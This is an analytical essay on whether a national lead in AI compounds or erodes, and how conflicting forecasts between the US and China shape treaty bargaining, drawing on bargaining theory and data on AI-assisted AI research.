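# Whether a lead in AI grows or fades, and how disagreement about it affects bargaining between states

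## The two forecasts and the terms needed to compare them

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI), the United States and China above all. At any moment, one of the two has better AI systems than the other. That lead may grow, because good AI systems help to build better ones, or fade, because a rival can learn, copy, buy or steal what the leader has. Governments act on a guess about which will happen whenever they restrict the sale of advanced chips or negotiate over limits on AI.

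Suppose two governments are considering a draft treaty that would freeze the best AI systems of both at their present level for five years. They have the same test results and agree on how far apart they are today. The government that is ahead expects its lead to triple without a treaty, so it would give up a large future advantage by signing. The one that is behind expects to catch up within five years, and the freeze would keep it in second place for that whole period. Both reject the draft. If instead the government ahead feared that its rival would catch up, and the one behind feared falling further back, the same draft might suit both.

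Even the size of today's gap is disputed. Business Today (2026) quoted a Stanford University report as finding that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", while the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. In the example, though, the two governments agree on the size of today's gap and disagree only about the future.

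### Why a lead might fade, and why it might grow

The leader is the state with the best AI systems, and the follower is the state trying to catch up. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) begins by asking whether an early lead in advanced AI tends to be self-limiting or self-reinforcing. By advanced AI, Sytsma means artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a person can do, but the question also applies to leads in less capable systems.

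People who think leads are self-limiting expect erosion, in which a lead shrinks as the follower learns, copies, buys or steals what the leader has. In this view, AI may transform whole economies and still behave like earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Rivals invest and imitate, and the main uncertainty is how long they take. Much of this erosion comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge and methods from the leader to others, for example through published papers or engineers who change jobs. Fast following means reproducing a result soon after someone else has shown it is possible, which lets the follower avoid many dead ends. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, such as answers collected from a rival company's chatbot. A thief could go further and take the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone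 with the weights and enough chips can run the model without having done the research behind it.

Kokotajlo (2019) gives one of the clearer statements of this forecast in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which argues against it. In Kokotajlo's summary, its proponents expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth spread over many projects. They expect trade and the theft of technology to keep rivals close, and coalitions to form against any front-runner. Kokotajlo granted that history offers some support for this view. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints.

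The rival forecast is compounding, in which a lead produces further advantage, so the gap grows without outside help. Its best-known mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. If the leader's systems are better at research, the leader starts each round from a stronger position. Sytsma also describes an economic route that doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Wide use of AI provides both experience that improves the systems and income that pays for more chips and data centres than the follower can afford.

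People who expect a lead to compound also have a reply to the British precedent. Kokotajlo argued that an entire economy leaks knowledge for decades, whereas one AI project would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

The two forecasts differ on which forces are stronger and for how long. Someone who expects a lead to erode can accept that the leader enjoys a good few years first, and someone who expects it to compound can accept that secrets get out. Sytsma's own simulations produce both outcomes, depending on the assumptions. A government that misjudges which outcome is coming may overreact to a lead that would have faded by itself, or wait too long while a temporary lead becomes lasting.

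### A gap in ability and a lag in months

A "lead" in AI can mean either a capability gap or a calendar lag. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two sides' best systems at one moment, measured on some scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current ability. Forecasters who mix up the two can disagree without noticing that they are measuring different things.

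Kokotajlo mixed them up in 2019, and later withdrew the argument for that reason in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world). The review illustrates the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows all the way up, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first.

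The same thing can happen with AI. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Models without that training had improved by about 6 points a year. A follower with a constant lag of six months is therefore 3 points behind at the slower pace and 7 points behind at the faster one, so the gap in points more than doubles.

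The lag is roughly the gap divided by the leader's recent pace, so the gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. If the gap in this example had grown only from 3 points to 4 while the leader's pace rose from 6 points a year to 14, the lag would have fallen from six months to about three and a half.

The 2019 argument had roughly this flaw. Kokotajlo imagined a leading project that hoards its discoveries and so pulls away from everyone else. But if the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, which the follower can also read, faster progress advances both projects. The leader's advantage in ideas then grows a little, while its advantage in time shrinks a great deal.

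A leader who predicts a wider gap and a follower who predicts a shorter lag may therefore both be right, and it is not obvious which measure a negotiator should care about. Even a short lag can matter, since a lot can happen in six months when progress is fast. Kokotajlo still holds that if AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could matter as much as a lead of 30 years did then. Whether the gap is growing also depends on how it is calculated. If ability doubles every year, a follower one year behind always has half the leader's ability, so the gap grows when measured as a difference but stays constant when measured as a ratio.

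The calendar lag is backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also estimates a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Using trend lines in the summer of 2026, scaling01 put Chinese models about six months behind on the first measure and 11 months behind on the second. Test results can establish the calendar lag, at least in principle, but the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up AI research. This distinction is central to the dispute between the two governments, because they can agree on the lag and still disagree widely about the forecast.

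### What each side will accept

The standard account of how such expectations affect a negotiation comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when both sides would be better off reaching the same result without fighting. In Fearon's example, two people must divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. A fight is therefore worth $30 on average to each person (half of $100, minus $20). Neither will accept less than $30, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

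Suppose states A and B dispute a prize of size 1, and let *x* be the share that goes to A. If A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, then war is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both prefer a deal to war when *x* lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to having no deal now. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so higher costs leave more room to agree. The result also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be split or one side can compensate the other. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold.

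The bargaining range also depends on what the two sides believe. If each person is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80. No division of $100 gives both of them $80, so the range disappears even though the money and the costs are the same as before. Optimism here means the amount by which the two sides' expected shares add up to more than the prize. In this example each expects the full $100, so optimism is $100. As a fraction of the prize, optimism is *p* + *r* − 1, where *p* is A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *r* is B's estimate of its own. A deal is possible only while optimism is smaller than the two sides' combined costs.

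With AI, the alternative to a deal is more likely to be continued competition than war, and competition has its own costs. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage argues that rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and Karl Mueller considers the danger that a state might attack a rival's AI facilities to stop it from winning. Avoiding such costs can make a treaty worthwhile for both sides, but not if their combined expectations of the race are too high. Suppose that if the race goes on, the leader expects to end up with 90 percent of what is at stake and the follower expects to end up with half. Their expectations add up to 140 percent, so no treaty will satisfy both unless avoiding the race is worth more than 40 percent of the stakes to the two of them together.

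Fearon gives three possible reasons why they disagree so widely when they have the same test results. Leaders may let emotion sway their judgment. The world may be so complex that competent analysts reach different conclusions about what a new technology will do. Or each side may know things that the other does not. Under a strict definition of rationality, only the third reason can explain disagreement between rational leaders, because perfectly rational people with the same information should reach the same conclusions. The second reason seems to explain much of the disagreement about AI, since there is so little precedent to learn from. Secrets probably contribute too. If American companies were holding back their most capable models in mid-2026, as scaling01 suspects, a government that knew what those models could do would have grounds for a different forecast.

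Expected future power belongs in the calculation because a state that grows stronger can demand better terms later. It can promise not to, but without an authority above both states, the other state has little reason to trust that promise. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war. A declining state may attack even if it never expects an invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. A government weighing an AI treaty has the same worry. It has to estimate what the other side could demand in five years, with and without the treaty, and that depends on whether it expects erosion or compounding.

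There is some evidence that people reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. These were not real decisions, but Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise trace an all-out race for AGI to the belief that whoever gets there first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that the risk of war depends less on the actual rate of progress than on what leaders believe about it. The belief that a lead will erode could even be calming. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results through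 espionage, and count on making better use of the technology. A government with that plan might well see an attack on American laboratories as counterproductive.

How much these forecasts matter depends on how much power a lead in AI gives. Fearon, in another chapter of the same collection, doubts that even a very large lead would let one nuclear-armed state dictate terms to another, because the weaker side could still destroy the stronger side's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, two governments could disagree sharply about how large the capability gap will be in five years, but much less about what each could force the other to concede on matters of survival. Their differing forecasts would then cause trouble mainly over lesser stakes, such as marginal territory, where Fearon accepts that the first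 state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might gain something.

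## How forecasts of future power decide whether a deal is possible now

In Fearon's example, the alternative to a deal is a fight that starts at once. Governments competing in AI can also turn down today's terms, keep competing, and bargain again in a few years, when one of them may be much stronger. So the terms each accepts today depend on what it expects to get later. Economists have worked on this kind of bargaining since the 1970s, at first to explain why some lawsuits go to trial. In their early models, conflicting forecasts are enough to block a deal. In later models, they block one only under certain conditions, and an AI race meets some of them.

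### The two-period condition

Suppose two sides must divide 100 points, which stand for everything at stake between them. They can agree now or in a second period, say five years from now. Waiting makes the points worth less, because the race uses up money and the sides go without the benefits of an agreement. Let *d* be the fraction of the points' value that remains after the wait. If *d* is 0.9, a point in five years is worth nine tenths of a point now.

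A side that expects a share of 80 later can have 80 × *d* in today's terms just by waiting, so it will refuse anything less. If the leader expects *L* for itself and the follower expects *F* for itself, the leader demands at least *dL* and the follower at least *dF*. Both demands must fit into the 100 points:

*d*(*L* + *F*) ≤ 100

If *d*(*L* + *F*) is at most 100, any leader share between *dL* and 100 − *dF* suits both sides; otherwise, no division does. When the two sides have the same forecast, *L* and *F* add up to exactly 100 and some division always suits both, so in this simple model only disagreement can prevent a deal.

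Now suppose *d* is 0.9, and the leader will get 80 later if its lead compounds and 50 if it erodes. The two forecasts combine in four ways.

| Leader expects | Follower expects | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Leader shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding (80 for itself) | Compounding (20 for itself) | 72 | 18 | 72 to 82 |
| Erosion (50 for itself) | Erosion (50 for itself) | 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
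| Compounding (80 for itself) | Erosion (50 for itself) | 72 | 45 | None |
| Erosion (50 for itself) | Compounding (20 for itself) | 45 | 18 | 45 to 82 |

When the two sides share a forecast, the range of acceptable deals is 10 points wide, whichever forecast it is. Two governments that both expect the follower to fall far behind can reach a deal as easily as two that both expect it to catch up, although the follower gets much less. The deal fails when the leader expects its lead to compound and the follower expects it to erode. The leader then demands 72 and the follower 45, which add up to 117, so no division satisfies both. If instead the leader expects erosion and the follower expects compounding, each side fears the other's future strength, and both will accept any leader share from 45 to 82. Advocates of a treaty therefore have no general reason to hope that leads compound or that they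 erode. Whether a deal is possible depends on which forecast each side believes, and for Washington and Beijing that is an empirical question.

Even if both states expect the lead in AI to grow, they may still fail to reach a deal, because the leader cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, restates political scientist Robert Powell's condition that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the whole surplus from a peaceful settlement.

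A share of 80 combines a guess about how large the gap will be with a guess about what such a gap is worth. If a modest lead would bring almost everything, a small disagreement about the gap becomes a large disagreement about shares. In *Bargaining with Optimism* (2010), a survey of this literature, the economist Muhamet Yildiz describes theoretical and experimental work by Andreoni and Madoff on a similar effect in court. They found that winner-take-all verdicts magnify the effect of optimism, so fewer cases settle than when a judge can award part of the claim.

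### How danger can rescue a deal

When the leader expects its lead to compound and the follower expects it to erode, their expected shares add up to 130. A deal becomes possible once *d* falls below 100/130, or about 0.77. At 0.75, for example, the leader demands 60 and the follower 37.5, so any leader share between 60 and 62.5 satisfies both. In general, the amount by which the expected shares exceed the whole prize (0.3 of the prize in this example) blocks a deal only if it is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*. When *d* is 0.9, this limit is about 0.11, so a deal is still possible if the expected shares add up to 111.

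Fear of a disaster during the wait lowers *d*. Suppose the ordinary costs of racing put *d* at 0.9, and both governments also believe there is a 15 percent chance that the race will end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Then *d* falls to 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, which is just low enough for a deal even though neither side has changed its mind about who would win.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It uses game theory to show that, contrary to a common claim, a state can pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without acting against its own interest. This holds when states believe that losing control of such a system would be harmful enough. According to the paper, there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but there are signs that governments are coming to see losing control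 as more harmful.

The fear makes a deal easiest to reach when both sides share it. If only the leader is afraid, the follower still demands 45, and the leader's *d* has to fall to about 0.69 before it will accept the remaining 55. If only the follower is afraid, the leader still demands 72, and the follower's *d* has to fall to 0.56. In both cases the frightened side accepts a smaller share, so each government has a reason to appear less afraid than it is. The fear lowers a government's demands only if the deal would remove the danger. If a government expects the same catastrophe to come from a third country or from cheating, it will value the agreement less too, and its demands will not fall.

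Dislike of risk can help in the same way. The shares so far are averages, and an average of 80 might be an 80 percent chance of everything and a 20 percent chance of nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the weaker side of such a gamble would value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources after superintelligence more than a 20 percent chance of controlling all of it. A cautious leader would likewise take less than 72 to avoid the 20 percent chance of getting nothing.

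### What today's gap still decides

The condition does not include the present gap in AI. Two governments could agree exactly on the size of that gap and still make demands that add up to 117, which is too much for a deal. Present strength matters once the demands are compatible, because it determines where in the range of possible deals the two sides end up.

Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, use a common rule for dividing what is at stake. Each side first gets what it expects it could have had by waiting, and the two then split the rest in proportion to their current bargaining power. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of that power. If both sides expect the lead to compound, they demand 72 and 18 points out of 100, which leaves 10. The leader gets 6 of those and ends up with 78. If the leader expects its lead to erode and the follower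 expects it to compound, their demands leave 37 points, and the leader ends up with about 67. Current power therefore matters most when both sides are pessimistic about their own prospects, because that leaves the most to divide. If the leader expects compounding and the follower expects erosion, nothing is left to divide, and widening the current lead without changing either forecast would not bring a deal closer.

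In practice, a wider lead would probably change forecasts, because governments judge the future gap partly from today's. But the two governments could still disagree, since the leader might think its lead will keep growing while the follower thinks it has peaked.

### Why lasting optimism need not block a deal

The two-period condition is limited because it assumes that bargaining ends after the second period. Whoever has the upper hand in that period can take nearly everything, because the other side has no further chance to bargain. Real negotiations usually last longer. Yildiz (2003) showed in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that in longer negotiations, the two sides agree immediately if both know that they will stay optimistic for long enough.

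In Yildiz's example, two people are dividing $100, which loses 30 percent of its value with each round of delay. In every round, one of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and each is certain of making all the later offers. If there are only two rounds, they cannot agree in the first. Each expects to make the offer in the second round and take everything, which will by then be worth $70. Neither will therefore accept less than $70 in the first round, and $100 is not enough to give both of them that much.

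With four rounds, the same two people settle at once, even though they are just as sure of themselves. In round three they would fail to agree, because each would hold out to make the last offer. Both can see this coming in round two, when refusing would mean waiting two more rounds for a prize worth only $49 in round two. Whoever makes the offer in round two must therefore leave the other person $49 and can keep $51. In round one, each expects to make that offer, but $51 in round two is worth only about $36 in round one. Each will therefore settle for about $36 in round one, and the $100 they are dividing is more than enough for both.

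The general proof follows the same path. Let *S* be the sum of what the two sides expect to get if they reach a certain round, as a fraction of the prize at that point. Let *S*′ be the same sum for the round after it, and let *y* be their optimism about who will make the offer. If they would agree in that round, then

*S* = 1 + *y*(1 − *dS*′)

The bracket is what remains after both sides have received their value from waiting, which is all that the side making the offer can gain. If the sides will still be optimistic in the next round, *S*′ is at least 1, so the bracket is at most 1 − *d*. Even if both sides are completely certain (*y* = 1), *S* is then at most 2 − *d*. One round earlier this is worth *d*(2 − *d*), which is never above 1 (with *d* at 0.9, it is 0.99). The sides therefore agree in that earlier round too, and the same argument applies to each round before it, back to the first.

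A rival that will always think itself strong will always bargain hard, so a state gains little from being strong against it. If the leader in AI expects its rival to keep predicting an imminent catch-up whatever happens, it should not count on easy concessions in five years, and so has a reason to accept less now.

Yildiz states that the theorem covers only optimism about shares in a future agreement. If a side instead expects to be able to walk away with something valuable without the other's consent, the other's stubbornness no longer matters. In his example, each side is sure that it could soon take well over half the prize on its own, so they fail to agree now, however long the bargaining could last.

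For AI, much depends on how the leader expects to get its 80 points. If it expects a decisive strategic advantage, it expects to take them without the follower's agreement, and the theorem does not apply. If a follower with nuclear weapons can always refuse, as Fearon argues, the leader has to negotiate for its 80 points, and the follower's obstinacy limits how much the leader can hope to get. So nuclear weapons may make a deal easier even when they don't bring the two forecasts closer together.

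More parties also make agreement harder. Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, studied bargaining among three or more parties who must all consent. In one example with three parties and five rounds, each party is certain that it will make every later offer, and each round of delay destroys 43 percent of the remaining value. The party that makes the second-round offer could keep about 60 percent of what is left, or about 34 percent of the original value. Each party expects to make that offer, so each demands about 34 percent in the first round. The three demands add up to slightly more than the whole, so the parties fail to agree in that round. Ali also found that when optimism is moderate, even many parties agree immediately if enough rounds remain. A treaty that needed the consent of several AI powers could still stall over forecasts that would not have prevented a deal between two of them.

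### Waiting for evidence

The theorem also assumes that nobody expects to change anyone's mind. Yildiz dropped this assumption a year later, in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), and found that the delays returned. Each side expects events to confirm its own forecast. If it thinks the other side is open to evidence, it expects that side to see its error soon and accept worse terms, so it has a reason to wait.

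Yildiz's formulas show how this could work with the numbers used above. Suppose the leader thinks it will have the upper hand in 80 percent of future rounds, while the follower thinks the leader will have it in only 50 percent. Each is about as confident in its estimate as if it had already watched ten rounds, and each round of delay shrinks the prize by 1 percent. After *t* rounds of shared experience, optimism is 3/(*t* + 10), so it starts at 0.3 and falls at a slowing rate. The two sides refuse to settle during the first five rounds, then agree at the next opportunity.

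By then optimism has fallen only to 0.2. It would take 287 rounds to reach 0.01, where it is too small to cause delay under any circumstances. The sides settle much earlier because new evidence now changes their views too slowly to be worth the wait. In Yildiz's model, both sides can work out the settlement date in advance but cannot settle sooner, because they disagree about the terms they will reach then. If both held the same views ten times as firmly, they would settle immediately. Delay of this kind can destroy about 17 percent of the prize, according to Yildiz's survey.

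Lawsuits provide some evidence for this account. The survey describes a study by Yasutora Watanabe, who fitted a model of this type to medical malpractice cases filed in Florida between 1985 and 1999. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs at first put their chance of winning at 96 percent on average, while defendants put it at 30 percent. The real chance was about 50 percent. Cases that settled took almost two years on average, and the model reproduced the pattern of delays well. But parties settle more often when an arbitrator must choose one of their two final offers than when the arbitrator can pick any figure, and Farber and Bazerman concluded that optimism alone cannot explain the difference.

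In the AI example, the next few generations of models may show the two governments how far AI can speed up AI research and whether a follower with fewer chips can stay close. A leader that expects these results to prove its lead is compounding would rather wait for them before negotiating, and so would a follower that expects them to show the gap closing. On Yildiz's account, a deal is hardest to reach when both sides think decisive evidence will arrive soon. They may find it easier to settle once neither expects the next test result to change the other's mind, even if they still disagree widely.

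### Waiting for power to settle

Simsek and Yildiz's model comes closest to the situation of the two governments. Both sides know the current balance of power, which stays the same until an important event, such as an election, changes it. They agree about how often such events occur, but each expects them to turn out in its favour. Their optimism about a future date is therefore the chance that an event will have happened by then, multiplied by their optimism about its outcome. This means their disagreement is slight for next week but can be large for the next decade.

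Suppose power will become fixed on a certain date. The sides will then have no reason to wait, so they will divide the dollar according to the power each has that day. Before then, each side expects to hold three quarters of the power on that date. If a dollar on that date is worth more than two thirds of a dollar now, each side expects waiting to be worth more than 2/3 × 3/4, or half a dollar, now. No division of one dollar gives both sides more than half, so they wait. In terms of the two-period condition, the expected shares add up to 150 and *d* is above two thirds.

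The delay comes from a change in how long power lasts. In this model, if power will always be as changeable as it is now, the sides agree immediately, however optimistic they are. Temporary power is worth little because it affects only the small gain from settling today instead of tomorrow. Lasting power is worth much more, so optimism about having it matters more too.

In Simsek and Yildiz's formula, current power has a weight of *ρ*/(*ρ* + 1 + *y*) in a settlement, where *ρ* is the yearly discount rate divided by the yearly rate of upheavals, and *y* is optimism about how an upheaval will turn out. If *ρ* will change on a given date, the sides hold out before that date if *y* times the weight after it is greater than *ρ* before it.

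Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent a year, *y* is 0.5, and upheavals come on average every two years before the date and once a century after it. Then *ρ* rises from 0.1 to 5. After the date, current power has a weight of 0.77, and 0.5 × 0.77 is about 0.38, well above 0.1. The sides therefore refuse every deal for roughly the last six years before the date. If upheavals kept coming every two years after the date, the weight would be only 0.06, and the sides would settle without delay.

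The authors find the same pattern in American politics. They cite political scientist David Mayhew's count of important laws from 1947 to 1990, in which Congress passed 25 percent fewer in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. In late 1999, House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts because they hoped to win back the presidency. After winning it, they passed a sweeping tax cut in 2001.

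The expected start of recursive self-improvement could have the same effect as such an election. A new model, a change in chip exports or a leaked technique can now alter the balance within months. Many people who expect compounding think this will end once AI systems do most AI research, because whoever is ahead at that point will extend their lead and keep it. If so, the balance then could decide the division of power for a very long time. Two governments might both believe this and each expect to be ahead when it happens. Each would then have a strong reason to hold out until that point.

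The comparison with a presidential election is imperfect. The date of the next election is known, but nobody knows when recursive self-improvement will start, or whether some of it already has. This uncertainty probably weakens the effect, since Simsek and Yildiz find that a deadline causes less delay when its date is less certain. Everyone also accepts that the election's winner will hold office for four years, while a follower that expects AI leads to erode may deny that any lead will last.

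The winner of a race to superintelligence might need nothing from anyone, whereas the winners of an election usually still need some of the losers' votes and so keep bargaining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever of them wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. After winning, neither would have any incentive to share. In that case, the start of recursive self-improvement is also a deadline for making a deal. Optimistic sides in the model tend to settle just before a deadline becomes a serious risk, but two governments that cannot tell when theirs will arrive could easily miss it.

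An AI treaty would also need to keep working after it is signed, but the bargaining models end at agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a test for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The test is whether each country could respond in time if the other secretly pushed ahead. The time available to respond changes during the pause, and when it gets shorter, the two countries need more monitoring. They can end up needing more than they are willing to pay for, so the agreement may become unsustainable before the gap between them has closed. A freeze therefore does not fix the balance of power in the way that an election result does.

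### Can rational governments keep disagreeing?

In all these models of delay, each side knows the other's forecast but does not revise its own in response. This is puzzling because Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that rational people must hold the same opinion under two conditions, even if they have quite different information. The first is that they start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. The second is that their current opinions are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

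Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other sees tails and estimates it at one third. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, because three heads in four tosses would also lead to an estimate of two thirds. But if they keep exchanging revised estimates, their estimates will end up equal.

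The theorem suggests that a frank exchange of forecasts should bring the two governments' combined expected shares down from 130 to 100, which would open a bargaining range. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, made a related argument about fighting. A rival's willingness to fight is a sign of strength, so it should make each side less confident. They prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war when, among other conditions, war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement. This result does not apply directly to AI, since either government can keep racing even if the other wants to stop.

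The two sides are also unlikely to share their forecasts frankly. Aumann's two people must trust each other's figures, but states that are bargaining have a reason to lie. Suppose the leader privately expects erosion, while the follower expects compounding. If the leader persuades the follower that it expects compounding too, the lowest share it appears willing to accept rises from 45 to 72. Yildiz notes that a side known to be optimistic gets better terms in these models, so if beliefs were private, both sides would try to build a reputation for optimism. A government's public confidence about its AI prospects is therefore weak evidence of what it believes.

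Common knowledge is also a demanding condition. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, showed that if the chain of "I know that you know" stops after any fixed number of steps, a common prior requires little more than that the two sides agree on which outcomes are possible. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, challenged Aumann's theorem by examining assumptions that its proof uses but its usual statement leaves out.

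Some economists reject the common prior itself. Its best-known defender, John Harsanyi, held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Stephen Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that people differ in their tastes but not in their prior probabilities. The same dispute arises in the study of war, where Smith and Stam (2006) defended a model in which two states have different priors about who would eventually win. They were replying to Fey and Ramsay (2005), who in *The Common Priors Assumption* accepted that these models are mathematically consistent but rejected the claims about the limits of common priors that Smith and Stam had used to justify such models.

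Yildiz defends differing priors by arguing that the theorems showing that opinions converge assume a long series of repeated experiments and observers who understand how the results relate to the truth. Bargaining power often depends on a single event with no close precedent, so two people can disagree about which past cases are similar, and the data will not settle it. The argument applies well to AI because recursive self-improvement is such an event. One analyst may compare it to earlier general-purpose technologies while another thinks no earlier technology is relevant, even if both know all the same facts.

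Hanson (2006) limits this defence by arguing that rational people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Two rational governments whose priors stayed different would therefore also have to disagree about where those priors came from. Each might think, for example, that its own analysts got their starting assumptions in a more reliable way. That belief is somewhat awkward for a rational government, though a real one could easily hold it.

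Real negotiators are often biased in this way. Yildiz's survey cites research in which union and school-board presidents in Pennsylvania held self-serving views about teachers' pay. People in such studies tend to recognise the bias in others but not in themselves. Aumann also allowed that people who respect each other's judgment may still suspect each other of systematic errors.

Disagreement can also persist among fully rational states that are uncertain about more than one thing. Debs models a strong and a weak state, each unsure of the other's capabilities and resolve. The strong state hopes its enemy will collapse after the first attack, while the weak state hopes to survive that attack and continue fighting until its enemy tires of the conflict. Debs sees this pattern in the Pacific War of 1941–1945. In an AI race, the leader might similarly count on the follower running short of chips,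 while the follower counts on the leader becoming unwilling to keep spending.

The source of the disagreement affects what negotiators can do about it. If each government knows something the other does not, such as what its unreleased models can do, then verifiable disclosures may bring their forecasts closer together. If the governments have different priors, they could share all their information and still demand 72 and 45. They would then need a deal that does not require them to agree on a forecast, such as one whose terms change as the lead grows or shrinks.

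## How a lead in AI could widen

A lead in AI could compound mainly because companies now use their best AI systems to help build the next ones. Higher revenue and more users can also speed up the leader's progress. But these advantages widen the lead only if the follower cannot speed up in the same way.

### The research loop

Developers of a new AI model write code, run experiments and decide which ideas to try. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how far the company, a leading American developer, has handed each of these jobs to its Claude models.

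The automation of AI research has gone furthest with code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculated that if the new code were as good as the old, each researcher's output would have more than doubled under standard economic models. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

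AI systems have also become good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. After each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

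A small trial by METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer to the situation of a leader and a follower because it compared people who had different models. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to speed up a training script. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast, though only on this one task.

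The evidence that AI can choose what to work on is weaker. In one project, Anthropic's agents tried to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who worked for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

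When AI speeds up coding, research as a whole speeds up by less, because the other tasks take as long as before. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, as its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it and have more ideas than they can pursue.

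The loop therefore strengthens as AI takes over the remaining jobs. Research speeds up, the next model arrives sooner, and that model can do more of the work on its successor. Anthropic's models have been moving in this direction. In March 2024 the best could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later the best could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

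### Faster progress for both sides, or a wider lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common view that, because of this loop, any gap can only grow and even a small lead becomes impossible to overcome.

The capability gap can widen while the follower stays the same number of months behind. This happens if the two sides have the same number of chips and each does its research with its own models, so that both accelerate in the same way.

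At a pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 8 points. If both sides speed up to 1.9 times that pace, the same lag equals a gap of about 15.5 points.

If only the leader speeds up and the follower continues at 14 points a year, the gap after one year is about 21 points and the lag is nine months. After two years, the gap is 33 points and the lag is 15 months. The follower is losing ground on both measures, and will keep losing it for as long as the leader is faster.

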